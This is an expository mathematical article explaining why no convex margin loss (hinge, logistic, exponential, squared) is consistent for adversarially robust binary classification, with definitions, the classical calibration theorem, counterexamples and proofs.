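# Why no convex margin loss is consistent for adversarially robust binary classification

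## What makes a loss consistent, and what changes when inputs can be perturbed?

Binary classification assigns one of two labels to an input, such as "malignant" or "benign" to a medical scan. Finding the rule with the fewest errors is computationally intractable, so learning algorithms usually minimise the average of a convex loss function instead. A loss is consistent if driving its average to the lowest possible value also drives the error rate to its lowest possible value. Statisticians have known since the mid-2000s which convex losses are consistent, and most of those in common use are. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, proved that no convex loss of the usual form remains consistent when an adversary may shift each input slightly before the classifier labels it.

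### Scores, errors and the Bayes classifier

Let x be an input, a point in d-dimensional space, and let y be its label, either +1 or −1. Pairs (x, y) come from some probability distribution that the learner knows only through a sample. The learner picks a score function f, which assigns a real number to every input, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted label. A score of exactly zero has to count as one label or the other, and here it counts as −1. The error rate, or classification risk, of f is

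R(f) = P( sign f(x) ≠ y ).

Labels can be noisy, in that two patients with identical scans may turn out differently. Let η(x) be the probability that the label is +1 given the input x. A classifier that answers +1 at x errs there with probability 1 − η(x), and one that answers −1 errs with probability η(x). The best rule therefore answers +1 where η(x) is above ½ and −1 where it is below, and at exactly ½ either answer will do. This rule is the Bayes classifier. Its error rate R*, the Bayes risk, is the average of the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x), and no classifier has a lower one. Any other score function exceeds it by

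R(f) − R* = E[ |2η(x) − 1| · 1{f(x) has the wrong sign} ],

where the indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A wrong sign at an input with η = 0.99 thus costs 0.98, a wrong sign at η = 0.51 costs only 0.02, and at η = ½ there is no wrong sign to have.

A learner who does not know η cannot compute the Bayes classifier, so the natural alternative is to look for the score function with the fewest errors on the sample. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, notes that this problem is typically NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm for it is known or expected. Gradient descent does not help either, because an error count is a sum of step functions. As Frank (2025) points out in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, the derivative of a step function is zero wherever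 it exists, so it does not show how to change the score function to reduce errors.

### Four convex losses

The standard remedy starts from the margin, the product y f(x). It is positive when the score has the same sign as the label, and it is large when the score is both correct and far from zero. A margin loss is a loss of the form φ(y f(x)) for some function φ of one real variable. Four choices of φ, written as functions of the margin α, cover most of classical practice:

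- hinge loss, φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0), used in support vector machines;
- logistic loss, φ(α) = ln(1 + e^(−α)), used in logistic regression;
- exponential loss, φ(α) = e^(−α), used in the boosting algorithm AdaBoost;
- squared loss, φ(α) = (1 − α)², used in least-squares classification.

All four are convex, so the line segment between any two points of the graph never dips below the graph. The practical value of this lies in the optimisation. If f is linear in its parameters, the average of φ(y f(x)) over the sample is a convex function of those parameters, and standard algorithms find its minimum efficiently. (For a neural network the average loss is no longer convex in the weights, though practitioners use the same losses.)

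The four losses treat mistakes very differently. At a margin of −2, a confident error, the hinge loss is 3, the logistic loss about 2.1, the exponential loss about 7.4 and the squared loss 9. At a margin of +3, the first three are at or near zero, but the squared loss is 4 because it rises again once the margin passes 1. The hinge, exponential and squared losses lie on or above the error count at every margin, and the logistic loss does so after division by ln 2. The average loss therefore gives an upper bound on the error rate, but this bound can be weak. If the best achievable average loss is 0.6, it guarantees only an error rate of at most 0.6, while random guessing achieves 0.5.

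### Consistency

What one would like to know is whether minimising the surrogate, the loss that stands in for the error count, ends at the Bayes risk. The surrogate risk of f is R_φ(f) = E[φ(y f(x))], the expected loss under the true distribution. A minimising sequence for it is a sequence of score functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … whose surrogate risk tends to the lowest value that any score function can reach or approach. The loss φ is consistent if, for every distribution of the data, every minimising sequence of the surrogate risk is also a minimising sequence of the error rate:

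R_φ(fₙ) → inf R_φ implies R(fₙ) → R*.

The definition uses sequences rather than minimisers for two reasons. First, a minimiser may not exist. For example, with the exponential loss and an input that always has the label +1, the expected loss e^(−f(x)) keeps falling as the score f(x) grows but never reaches its infimum of zero. Second, training algorithms are iterative, so they already produce a sequence of increasingly better score functions.

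Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, distinguish three sources of error: a finite sample, a limited family of score functions, and the replacement of the error count with φ. The definition of consistency isolates the third. It removes the first by using exact expectations and the second by allowing all measurable functions, which include any function one could write down. If a loss fails under these conditions, more data or a larger model will not fix it.

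### The classical theorem

Without an adversary, whether a loss is consistent comes down to what happens at a single input. The surrogate risk is an average over inputs, and the learner may choose the score at each input without regard to the scores elsewhere. So it is enough to study the conditional risk

C(η, α) = η φ(α) + (1 − η) φ(−α),

which is the expected loss of a score α at an input whose label is +1 with probability η. Its infimum over α is written C*(η).

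Take the logistic loss at an input with η = 0.7. The conditional risk is 0.7 ln(1 + e^(−α)) + 0.3 ln(1 + e^α). Its derivative with respect to α is (0.3 e^α − 0.7)/(1 + e^α), which vanishes when e^α = 0.7/0.3. The best score is therefore ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. It is positive, so the predicted label is +1, as the Bayes classifier has it. The conditional risk at this score is about 0.611, whereas the lowest conditional risk that any zero or negative score attains is ln 2, about 0.693, at α = 0. Hence a score function whose conditional risk at this input comes within 0.08 of the optimum must have the right sign there. Zhang worked out the best score and the lowest conditional risk for all four losses:

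| Loss | Best score at η | C*(η) | Best score at η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | sign(2η − 1) | 2 min(η, 1 − η) | 1 |
| Logistic | ln(η/(1 − η)) | −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η) | 0.85 |
| Exponential | ½ ln(η/(1 − η)) | 2√(η(1 − η)) | 0.42 |
| Squared | 2η − 1 | 4η(1 − η) | 0.4 |

Bartlett and colleagues turned the gap between 0.611 and 0.693 into a definition. A loss is classification-calibrated if, for every η other than ½, the lowest conditional risk among scores that are zero or have the wrong sign is strictly higher than C*(η). The definition leaves out η = ½, where both labels err equally often. They proved that a non-negative margin loss is consistent exactly when it is classification-calibrated, and that for convex losses there is a very simple test:

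A convex margin loss φ is consistent if and only if φ is differentiable at 0 and φ′(0) < 0.

All four losses pass, with slopes at zero of −1, −½, −1 and −2 in the order of the table. (The hinge loss has a kink, but at 1.)

To see that the condition is sufficient, suppose η is above ½. The slope of C(η, α) at α = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0), which is negative, so some small positive score has a conditional risk below φ(0). If α is zero or negative, convexity gives C(η, α) ≥ φ((2η − 1)α). The argument (2η − 1)α is also zero or negative, and φ is at least φ(0) there because it is convex with negative slope at 0. Every score that is zero or negative therefore has a higher conditional risk than that small positive score. The case of η below ½ follows by symmetry.

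Bartlett and colleagues give an example of a loss that is inconsistent because it is not differentiable at zero. Let φ(α) be e^(−2α) for α ≤ 0 and e^(−α) for α > 0. This function is strictly convex and decreasing, and it lies above the error count everywhere. Its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero, so the best score is exactly 0 for every η between ⅓ and ⅔. At an input with η = 0.4, the scores 1, ½, ⅓, … make the conditional risk converge to its minimum, but they all predict +1, which is the wrong label.

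The theorem also comes with a rate. For a convex, classification-calibrated loss, Bartlett and colleagues showed that every score function satisfies

ψ( R(f) − R* ) ≤ R_φ(f) − inf R_φ, where ψ(θ) = φ(0) − C*((1 + θ)/2).

For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so the error rate exceeds the Bayes risk by no more than the hinge risk exceeds its own minimum. The squared loss has ψ(θ) = θ², which gives a weaker bound. If the surrogate risk is within 0.01 of its minimum, the bound allows an error rate up to 0.1 above the Bayes risk.

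Some of the credit for the theorem belongs to Zhang, who had earlier proved a comparison of this kind for convex losses under a growth condition that his main examples satisfy. In a 2007 paper on comparing loss functions, Ingo Steinwart extended the one-input-at-a-time method into a general theory of calibration.

### Inputs that an adversary can move

Around 2013 two research groups reported that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. The usual mathematical model of such an attack fixes a perturbation radius ε and lets the adversary replace x by any point x′ in the ε-ball around it, the set of points at distance at most ε in some chosen norm. The adversary knows the classifier and the true label. The classifier then errs on (x, y) if even one point of the ball receives the wrong label, and the adversarial risk is the probability of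 this event:

R_ε(f) = P( sign f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within ε of x ).

An input close to the decision boundary therefore counts as an error whatever its label. Suppose inputs are real numbers, f(x) = x, and the adversary can move an input by up to ε = 0.1. If the input 0.05 has label +1, the classifier gets it right, but the adversary can move it to −0.05, where the classifier gets it wrong. If the label is −1, the classifier is wrong without any attack.

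The adversarial risk is as hard to minimise as the ordinary error rate, so again a surrogate takes its place. The adversarial surrogate risk is the expected value of the largest loss within the ball:

R_φ,ε(f) = E[ sup φ(y f(x′)) over x′ within ε of x ].

This is the objective of adversarial training, a popular method for making classifiers robust (Frank, 2024, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*). In the example above, the logistic loss of the input 0.05 with label +1 is about 0.668 without an adversary and 0.718 with one.

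For a loss that never increases with the margin, such as the hinge, logistic or exponential loss, the supremum takes a simple form when φ is continuous. If the label is +1, the worst case is φ of the lowest score in the ball. If the label is −1, it is φ of minus the highest score in the ball. The expected loss at an input with η(x) = η is then

η φ(lowest score within ε) + (1 − η) φ(−highest score within ε).

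This expression contains two numbers instead of the single number f(x), and both depend on the scores at neighbouring points. Those points may also lie in the balls around other inputs, so the learner can no longer choose the score at each input separately.

The target also changes, from the ordinary Bayes classifier to an adversarial Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible adversarial risk for a given distribution. The two can disagree even at inputs where one label is much more likely than the other. Suppose the data consist of two equally frequent inputs on the real line, 0 with η = 0.9 and 1 with η = 0.2. The Bayes classifier predicts +1 at 0 and −1 at 1, for an error rate of (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. With ε = 0.4 the two balls do not overlap, so a classifier can give each ball its own label and keep the adversarial risk at 0.15. With ε = 0.6 both balls contain the point 0.5, so they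 cannot each have a different label throughout. If a ball contains both labels, the adversary can always cause an error at its centre, so the best choice is to use the same label everywhere. Predicting +1 everywhere gives an adversarial risk of (0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.45, and predicting −1 everywhere gives 0.55. The adversarial Bayes classifier therefore predicts +1 at the input 1, even though four in five labels there are −1.

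Several groups proved in 2021 that an adversarial Bayes classifier exists under mild conditions. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a version that holds for every data distribution on d-dimensional space.

### The negative result

With these definitions the notion of consistency carries over word for word. A loss φ is adversarially consistent at radius ε if, for every distribution of the data, every minimising sequence of the adversarial surrogate risk is also a minimising sequence of the adversarial risk. At ε = 0 this is ordinary consistency, and the hinge, logistic, exponential and squared losses all have it. The theorem of Meunier and colleagues is that nothing of this survives at any positive radius:

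For every ε > 0, no convex margin loss is adversarially consistent.

The result covers every convex φ with non-negative values, whatever its slope at zero. It holds in d-dimensional space with any norm, and more generally in well-behaved metric spaces where every ball contains at least two points. Meunier and colleagues prove it using a condition on single inputs that any adversarially consistent loss must satisfy. Convex losses violate this condition where the two labels are equally likely. They remain inconsistent even when ε is very small, though the distribution on which they fail may change with ε.

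As in the classical theory, the score functions here range over all measurable functions, a far larger class than any one model can represent. Restricting them to a realistic class does not obviously restore the guarantee. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) studies bounds on excess adversarial risk in terms of excess surrogate risk within a fixed family of score functions, similar to the bound ψ gives in the classical case. It proves that no non-trivial bound of this kind exists for convex losses maximised over the ball, under mild assumptions that most families used in practice satisfy.

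Consistency is a claim about every distribution and every minimising sequence, so a single exception refutes it. Under the theorem, each convex φ and each ε > 0 have at least one distribution and one sequence of score functions for which the adversarial surrogate risk tends to its minimum but the adversarial risk does not. The adversarial risk may still tend to its minimum for other minimising sequences on that distribution, and for all minimising sequences on other distributions. Meunier and colleagues show that a classically calibrated loss remains adversarially consistent for any distribution on which some classifier achieves an adversarial risk of zero, and Frank calls the distribution behind the known counterexample atypical. The theorem rules out a proof that adversarial training with the logistic loss succeeds on every dataset, which is the kind of guarantee the classical theorem gave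 for ordinary training, but it does not imply that adversarial training will fail on a particular dataset.

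## How is it proved that every convex margin loss fails?

One data distribution and one minimising sequence of score functions are enough to refute adversarial consistency for a given loss. Meunier and colleagues use an example that works for every convex loss and every perturbation radius ε > 0. It places all the data at a single input where both labels are equally likely, and its score functions take tiny positive and tiny negative values close to that input.

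### With equally likely labels, zero is an optimal score

At an input with η = ½, the conditional risk of a score α is ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α). Zero is the midpoint of α and −α, so convexity gives

½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) ≥ φ(0).

A score of α = 0 turns this into an equality. Hence C*(½) = φ(0), and a score of zero attains it. For the four classical losses the left-hand side works out as follows:

- hinge loss: 1 if α lies between −1 and 1, and (1 + |α|)/2 otherwise;
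- logistic loss: ln(e^(α/2) + e^(−α/2));
- exponential loss: (e^α + e^(−α))/2;
- squared loss: 1 + α².

For the logistic, exponential and squared losses, zero is the only optimal score. For the hinge loss, every score from −1 to 1 is optimal, including zero.

Now let every data point sit at the same input x₀, with label +1 half of the time and −1 the other half. The adversary is free to leave the input where it is, so the worst loss in the ball is at least the loss at x₀ itself. Every score function f therefore satisfies

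R_φ,ε(f) ≥ ½φ(f(x₀)) + ½φ(−f(x₀)) ≥ φ(0).

The constant score f = 0 has adversarial surrogate risk exactly φ(0), so this is the minimum. The adversarial risk is at least ½, because whichever label f gives to x₀, half of the data carry the other one. A classifier that predicts the same label everywhere attains ½, because moving the input cannot change its prediction.

### The counterexample

For n = 1, 2, 3, …, define

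fₙ(x₀) = −1/n, and fₙ(x) = 1/n at every other point x.

However small ε is, the ε-ball around x₀ contains x₀ and some other point, so the adversary can choose between the scores −1/n and 1/n. If the label is +1, the largest loss is the larger of φ(1/n) and φ(−1/n). If the label is −1, the loss of a score α is φ(−α), and the largest loss is again the larger of the same two numbers. So

R_φ,ε(fₙ) = max( φ(1/n), φ(−1/n) ).

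A convex function that is finite on the whole real line is continuous, so both numbers tend to φ(0), the minimum of the adversarial surrogate risk. The functions fₙ therefore form a minimising sequence.

The adversary can make fₙ misclassify the input whichever label it has. When the label is +1, the adversary leaves the input at x₀, where the score is negative. When the label is −1, it moves the input to a neighbouring point, where the score is positive. Thus R_ε(fₙ) = 1 for every n, while the optimum is ½. This completes the proof that φ is not adversarially consistent.

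For the hinge, logistic, exponential and squared losses, the larger of the two numbers is φ(−1/n):

| Loss | Surrogate risk, n = 10 | Surrogate risk, n = 100 | Minimum φ(0) | Adversarial risk, every n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1.100 | 1.010 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | 0.744 | 0.698 | 0.693 | 1 |
| Exponential | 1.105 | 1.010 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared | 1.210 | 1.020 | 1 | 1 |

Without an adversary, any classifier whose hinge risk is within 0.01 of the minimum has an error rate within 0.01 of the Bayes risk. Here f₁₀₀ has an adversarial hinge risk within 0.01 of the minimum, but an adversarial risk 0.5 above the minimum. The excess surrogate risk goes to zero while the excess adversarial risk stays at 0.5, so no bound of the classical kind can hold.

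Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, use a two-point version of the example to rule out such a bound. Their inputs are −1 and 1, each with equally likely labels, and the adversary can move either input to the other. A score function with the value δ at 1, −δ at −1 and something in between elsewhere has adversarial surrogate risk φ(−δ), which tends to φ(0) as δ shrinks, and its adversarial risk is 1. (The paper prints ½(φ(δ) + φ(−δ)) for the surrogate risk. That is the risk if the inputs stay put, but the limit is the same.)

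Linear classifiers whose weight shrinks towards zero also show that consistency fails, so the failure does not depend on fₙ having a different value at one isolated point. With x₀ = 0 on the real line, the linear score functions x/n range from −ε/n to ε/n over the ball from −ε to ε. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the endpoints, so the adversarial surrogate risk is the larger of φ(ε/n) and φ(−ε/n), which again tends to φ(0). Both signs occur in the ball, so the adversarial risk is 1.

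### Which losses the proof covers

The argument uses convexity twice: in the midpoint inequality and to obtain continuity. It does not use the slope of φ at zero.

The proof also does not assume that the loss falls as the margin grows, so it covers the squared loss, which rises again once the margin passes 1. For such a loss, the worst case for a +1 label may be the highest score in the ball instead of the lowest. With fₙ, the worst case is the larger of the two losses. At n = 10, the squared loss is 0.81 at a margin of 0.1 and 1.21 at −0.1, so the worst case is 1.21. Unlike the proof by Meunier and colleagues, Frank and Niles-Weed's work is restricted to losses that are non-increasing and tend to zero at large margins, which excludes the squared loss.

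The failure also does not depend on how a zero score is classified, because fₙ is never zero. Continuous non-convex losses with C*(½) = φ(0), such as the ordinary sigmoid, fail on the same example.

### Spreading the data out

A distribution concentrated at one point is hardly realistic, and one could hope that the failure disappears once the data have a density. Frank and Niles-Weed show that it does not. They let both classes be uniform on the same ball, with radius R and centre at the origin, and give the adversary a radius of ε = 2R. The labels are again equally likely at every input, so the minimum adversarial surrogate risk is φ(0) and the minimum adversarial risk is ½, by the same two lower bounds as before. Their score functions are

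fₙ(0) = 1/n, and fₙ(x) = −1/n at every other point x.

Any two points in the data ball are at most 2R apart. The adversary can therefore move any input to the origin, where the prediction is +1, or to a point where the prediction is −1. For a non-increasing loss, the adversarial surrogate risk is φ(−1/n), as in the one-point example, and the adversarial risk is 1.

The probability of drawing the origin is zero, so without an adversary fₙ almost surely predicts −1, and its error rate is ½, the Bayes risk. The origin matters only because the adversary can move every input onto it. Frank later gave the same example with ε = R, which is enough because no input is further than R from the origin.

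The radius ε can be arbitrarily small. We can choose a grid over the input space fine enough that every ball of radius ε contains a grid point, and define fₙ to be 1/n on the grid and −1/n off it. Then fₙ takes both signs in every ball, so the same calculation applies. This works for any distribution with η = ½ everywhere.

The argument also works without noisy labels, because the adversary can produce the tie. Suppose half of the data are at the input −1 with label +1, and the other half are at the input 1 with label −1. With ε = 1, the adversary can move both inputs to 0. The adversarial surrogate risk of any f is then at least ½φ(f(0)) + ½φ(−f(0)), so its minimum is again φ(0), attained by f = 0. Whatever label the classifier gives to 0, the adversary can cause an error on half of the data, so the adversarial risk is at least ½, which a constant classifier attains.

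The scores x/n reach a low of −2/n on the ball around −1, which runs from −2 to 0, and a high of 2/n on the ball around 1. If φ is non-increasing (and also for the squared loss), the worst loss is therefore φ(−2/n) for both labels. This tends to φ(0) as n grows, so the adversarial surrogate risk gets arbitrarily close to the minimum. But x/n has the wrong sign at both inputs even without an adversary, so its ordinary error rate is 1 on a dataset that a classifier could label perfectly.

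Frank extends the ±1/n construction to a wider class of distributions with a density, including two Gaussian classes whose means are close together relative to ε. The extended construction keeps an optimal score wherever a worst-case attack leaves one label more likely, and uses ±1/n where the attack leaves both labels equally likely.

### Why the same tie is harmless without an adversary

In ordinary classification, zero is also an optimal score when the two labels are equally likely, and a minimising sequence may approach it from either side. The classical theorem still holds because the sign does not matter at such an input. Without an adversary, the classifier gives x₀ only one label, which is wrong half of the time whether it is +1 or −1. In the one-point example, where fₙ(x₀) = −1/n, the error rate without an adversary is therefore ½, which is optimal.

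For a classically consistent loss, zero can be an optimal score only at a tie, when η = ½. Frank and Niles-Weed derive this from symmetry. Exchanging the two labels turns C(η, α) into C(1 − η, −α), so if zero is optimal at η, it is also optimal at 1 − η. A zero score is assigned the label −1, so consistency requires −1 to be a best label in both cases. This means η ≤ ½ and 1 − η ≤ ½, so η = ½. When there is no tie, optimal and nearly optimal scores both have the correct sign.

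Under attack, the classifier can be wrong on both labels because the adversary chooses the point after seeing the label. At an input with η(x) = η the expected error is

η · 1{some score in the ball is ≤ 0} + (1 − η) · 1{some score in the ball is > 0}.

If all the scores in the ball have the same sign, only one of the indicators is 1, and the expected error is η or 1 − η. If the ball contains both signs, both indicators are 1, so the expected error is 1. For an isolated input, the lowest possible expected error is min(η, 1 − η), so a ball with mixed signs has an excess error of max(η, 1 − η), which is at least ½. Without an adversary, the excess error from a wrong sign is |2η − 1|, which approaches 0 as η approaches ½.

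For example, when all the data lie at one point with η = 0.51, the labels are almost tied. Under the logistic loss, the lowest conditional risk is then 0.69295, and any score that is zero or negative has a risk of at least ln 2, about 0.69315. If the adversarial surrogate risk is within 0.0002 of its minimum, every score in the ball must therefore be positive, and the classifier is optimal. Minimizing the surrogate still gives an optimal classifier in the limit, but the tolerance is tiny. For n = 10,000, the function fₙ has an adversarial surrogate risk of about 0.69320, only 0.00025 above the minimum, but its adversarial risk is 1 instead of 0.49. In ordinary classification, the same small gap in the logistic loss separates the optimal score from scores with the wrong sign, but a wrong sign raises the error rate by only 0.02. At η = ½ the gap is zero, and the loss does not prevent mixed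 signs.

### Exact minimisers do not go wrong

The functions fₙ come arbitrarily close to the minimum but never reach it. They cannot reach it when φ′(0) < 0, because every score function that attains the minimum in the one-point example is also adversarially optimal.

To see this, let m be the infimum and M the supremum of the scores in the ball around x₀. For the label +1 the worst loss is at least φ(m), and for the label −1 it is at least φ(−M). (If m or M is infinite, the surrogate risk is infinite too, because a convex function with negative slope at zero grows without limit to the left.) Convexity gives

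½φ(m) + ½φ(−M) ≥ φ(−(M − m)/2) ≥ φ(0) + ½|φ′(0)|(M − m).

The first inequality follows from the definition of convexity at the midpoint of m and −M. The second holds because a convex function lies on or above its tangent at zero. If f attains the minimum φ(0), then M = m, so its scores are constant on the ball. It therefore predicts one label throughout, and its adversarial risk is ½.

The same inequality implies that if a function's adversarial surrogate risk is within Δ of its minimum, its scores in the ball differ by at most 2Δ/|φ′(0)|. For the hinge loss and Δ = 0.01, this limit is 0.02, which equals the difference between the two values of f₁₀₀. Minimising the surrogate therefore makes the scores nearly constant, but their signs can still differ. For example, scores between −0.01 and 0.01 can give different labels, even though the same spread around 0.5 would not.

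For the hinge loss, a minimising sequence can avoid this failure, for instance by keeping the score at ½ throughout. The logistic, exponential and squared losses don't allow this, because zero is their only optimal score at a tie, so every minimising sequence has scores at x₀ that tend to zero. Some of these sequences, such as the constant functions 1/n, are still adversarially optimal, but they have the same limiting surrogate risk as the sequences that fail.

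Li and Telgarsky prove that exact minimisers are safe far beyond the one-point case. They allow any distribution on the unit ball of d-dimensional space, noisy labels and quite general sets of perturbations. Their loss is convex and non-increasing, has a continuous derivative and tends to zero at large margins, as the logistic and exponential losses do. Such a loss is a weighted sum of step functions:

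φ(z) = ∫ 1{z < t} · (−φ′(t)) dt, over all real t.

If one substitutes this into the adversarial surrogate risk, the result is an integral over thresholds t. At each t the integrand is a weighted adversarial error of the classifier that predicts +1 where the score is at least t and −1 elsewhere. An error on a +1 label has weight −φ′(t), and an error on a −1 label has weight −φ′(−t). Li and Telgarsky then construct one score function that has the lowest possible weighted error at all thresholds simultaneously. Any exact minimiser of the integral has to match it at every threshold. At t = 0 both weights equal −φ′(0), so if this is positive, an exact minimiser also has the lowest possible adversarial risk. (Scores of +∞ and −∞ are allowed here.)

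The same integral explains how a sequence can fail. The surrogate risk aggregates errors over all thresholds, but the adversarial risk depends only on the errors at threshold zero. In the one-point example, only thresholds between −1/n and 1/n separate the two scores of fₙ and give the ball mixed labels. This band contributes φ(−1/n) − φ(0) to the excess surrogate risk, which goes to zero as the band narrows. But the band contains zero, the threshold the classifier uses, for every n. Moving the threshold to 2/n would make fₙ predict −1 everywhere and reduce its adversarial risk to ½.

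Frank and Niles-Weed show that, without an adversary, a non-increasing loss that tends to zero is consistent if and only if every minimiser of its surrogate risk, including any with infinite scores, also minimises the error rate. Checking minimisers is therefore enough to decide whether such a loss is consistent in ordinary classification, but not in the adversarial setting. There, the logistic loss passes the check, by the result of Li and Telgarsky, but is still inconsistent.

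### The jump at zero

The functions fₙ converge uniformly to the constant function 0, since no score is further than 1/n from zero. The loss φ is continuous, so the adversarial surrogate risk of fₙ converges to that of the zero function. The adversarial risk of fₙ does not converge to that of the zero function, because the error indicator jumps at a score of zero. The adversarial risk is 1 for every fₙ but ½ for the zero function, which predicts −1 everywhere.

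The classical proof has to deal with the same jump at zero. Suppose the scores αₙ at some input form a minimising sequence of the conditional risk. A subsequence converges to an optimal score a, possibly infinite. If a is not zero, the scores in the subsequence eventually have the same sign as a and give the correct label. If a is zero, then η = ½ and both labels are optimal. Without an adversary, the scores can therefore approach the jump only where crossing it doesn't increase the classification error. With an adversary, the error at exactly these inputs rises by ½ if scores inside the ball lie on both sides of the jump.

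Frank and Niles-Weed describe the same obstacle in terms of the adversary's attack. Along any minimising sequence of the adversarial surrogate risk, an attack that is optimal for the problem as a whole becomes, in the limit, a strongest attack on the individual score functions as measured by φ. Proving that the sequence also minimises the adversarial risk would require the attack to be strongest as measured by errors too. In the one-point example, leaving every input at x₀ is an optimal attack for the surrogate. Against f₁₀₀, it achieves an expected hinge loss of ½(1.01 + 0.99) = 1. The best attack moves the inputs with label −1, which raises the expected hinge loss only to 1.01 but the error rate from ½ to 1. As n grows, the increase in loss tends to zero, while the increase in the error rate remains ½.

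## Why is calibration at each point no longer enough?

Under the classical theorem, we can determine whether a loss is consistent by studying one input at a time. This works because, without an adversary, the learner can choose the score at each input freely. Once an adversary can move inputs, the choices at different inputs constrain each other, so a loss that is calibrated at every input may still not be consistent on the distribution as a whole. This can happen even without label noise.

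### The reduction to single inputs

Without an adversary, the surrogate risk is the average R_φ(f) = E[C(η(x), f(x))]. It cannot be lower than E[C*(η(x))], because C*(η(x)) is the lowest possible conditional risk at x. It can also get arbitrarily close to this bound. For any tolerance t > 0, the learner picks at each x a score with conditional risk within t of C*(η(x)). These scores together define a score function, since the choice at one input does not restrict the choice at another. Therefore

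inf R_φ(f) = E[ C*(η(x)) ].

*Surrogate Loss Functions*, a chapter of Steinwart and Christmann's textbook on support vector machines, proves this identity for every non-negative loss that depends on f only through f(x). Most of the proof shows that the separate choices form a measurable function.

Steinwart calls a loss minimisable for a given distribution if, for every tolerance, a single score function has conditional risk within that tolerance of the lowest possible value at every input. An ordinary margin loss always has this property when the score function can be any measurable function.

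Consistency now follows from calibration. Let fₙ be a minimising sequence, so that the average of C(η(x), fₙ(x)) − C*(η(x)) tends to zero. This difference is never negative, so values at different inputs cannot cancel, and along some subsequence it tends to zero at almost every input. If the loss is classification-calibrated, the scores at each of these inputs eventually have the right sign, except where η = ½ and both signs are equally good. The probability of an error at each input is at most 1, so the average converges too, and the error rate along the subsequence tends to the Bayes risk. The same argument applies to every subsequence of fₙ, so the error rate of the whole sequence tends to the Bayes risk.

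### Overlapping balls

With an adversary, the expected loss at an input x with η(x) = η is

C_ε(x, η, f) = η · sup φ(f(x′)) + (1 − η) · sup φ(−f(x′)),

where both suprema run over the points x′ within ε of x. This adversarial conditional risk depends on f throughout the ball, as Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, stress. The adversarial surrogate risk is still an average over inputs, R_φ,ε(f) = E[C_ε(x, η(x), f)], but where two balls overlap, the score that suits one input may be bad for the other.

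For a single input, the adversary makes no difference to the best achievable value. Meunier and colleagues proved that for every continuous margin loss, every x and every η,

inf C_ε(x, η, f) = C*(η),

where the infimum is over all score functions f. The left-hand side cannot be smaller, because the adversary may leave the input where it is. It cannot be larger either, because the learner may give every point the same score α. Moving the input then changes nothing, and the adversarial conditional risk is C(η, α), which can be made as close to C*(η) as one likes. The same holds for the classification error, whose lowest value at a single input is min(η, 1 − η) with or without an adversary.

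The average of the pointwise minima is E[C*(η(x))], which is also the lowest surrogate risk without an adversary. The adversary leaves this average unchanged because each input may use a different constant, but one score function cannot in general realise all these constants at once. So if the adversary raises the lowest achievable surrogate risk at all, that risk exceeds the average of the pointwise minima, and the loss is not minimisable for this distribution.

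The earlier example with equally frequent inputs at 0 and 1, where η is 0.9 and 0.2, shows the size of the effect. For the hinge loss, the pointwise minima are 0.2 and 0.4, with average 0.3. If ε = 0.6, both balls contain the point 0.5. Let s be the score there. The adversary can move both inputs to 0.5, so the adversarial hinge risk is at least

0.55 φ(s) + 0.45 φ(−s) ≥ C*(0.55) = 0.9,

where 0.55 is the average of 0.9 and 0.2. A constant score of 1 attains this value. The overlap therefore triples the lowest hinge risk, from 0.3 to 0.9, just as it triples the lowest classification error from 0.15 to 0.45.

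### Two inputs with certain labels

Suppose half of the data is at x = −1 with label −1 and the other half is at x = 1 with label +1, so the sign of x predicts the labels perfectly. If ε = 1.2, the ball around −1 runs from −2.2 to 0.2 and the ball around 1 runs from −0.2 to 2.2, so they overlap from −0.2 to 0.2.

A classifier that answers −1 throughout the left ball makes no error at x = −1, and one that answers +1 throughout the right ball makes no error at x = 1, so both pointwise minima of the classification error are 0. The pointwise minima of the hinge, logistic, exponential and squared losses are also 0, since each loss reaches or approaches zero for suitable scores.

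No classifier can achieve both minima, because the adversary can move both inputs to the point 0. The lower bounds from the earlier noise-free example therefore apply here too, so the adversarial risk is at least ½ and, for a convex φ, the adversarial surrogate risk is at least φ(0). The zero function attains both bounds, but the average of the pointwise minima is 0 for all four losses.

The score functions fₙ(x) = sign(x)/n, with fₙ(0) = −1/n, take both values 1/n and −1/n in each ball. As in the one-point counterexample, their adversarial surrogate risk therefore tends to the minimum φ(0), but their adversarial risk is 1 for every n.

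Without an adversary, every fₙ labels all of the data correctly, so checking accuracy on clean data would not reveal the problem. In the earlier noise-free example, that check would have revealed it, because the shrinking linear scores had an ordinary error rate of 1.

A smaller radius removes the problem. With ε = 0.9 the two balls are disjoint, so the learner can choose the scores in each ball separately. Large positive scores on the right and large negative scores on the left bring the logistic risk close to zero. For all four losses, if the adversary can cause an input to be misclassified, the worst-case loss at that input is at least φ(0). The adversarial risk is therefore at most R_φ,ε(f)/φ(0) and must tend to 0 along every minimising sequence. The functions sign(x)/n now have zero adversarial risk, but they are no longer a minimising sequence because their surrogate risk tends to φ(0)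 instead of 0.

### The tie that the adversary creates

Calibration could not have prevented the failure at ε = 1.2. It guarantees a near-optimal label at an input only if the conditional risk there is close to its pointwise minimum. In the two-point example, the average excess over the pointwise minima is at least φ(0) for every score function. The condition is therefore never met at both inputs, and calibration gives no guarantee for minimising sequences.

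Consistency depends on the data after the attack. Even if η(x) is 0 or 1 at every input, a convex margin loss can still be inconsistent, because the adversary can move both inputs to 0 and create the 50:50 ambiguity of the one-point counterexample.

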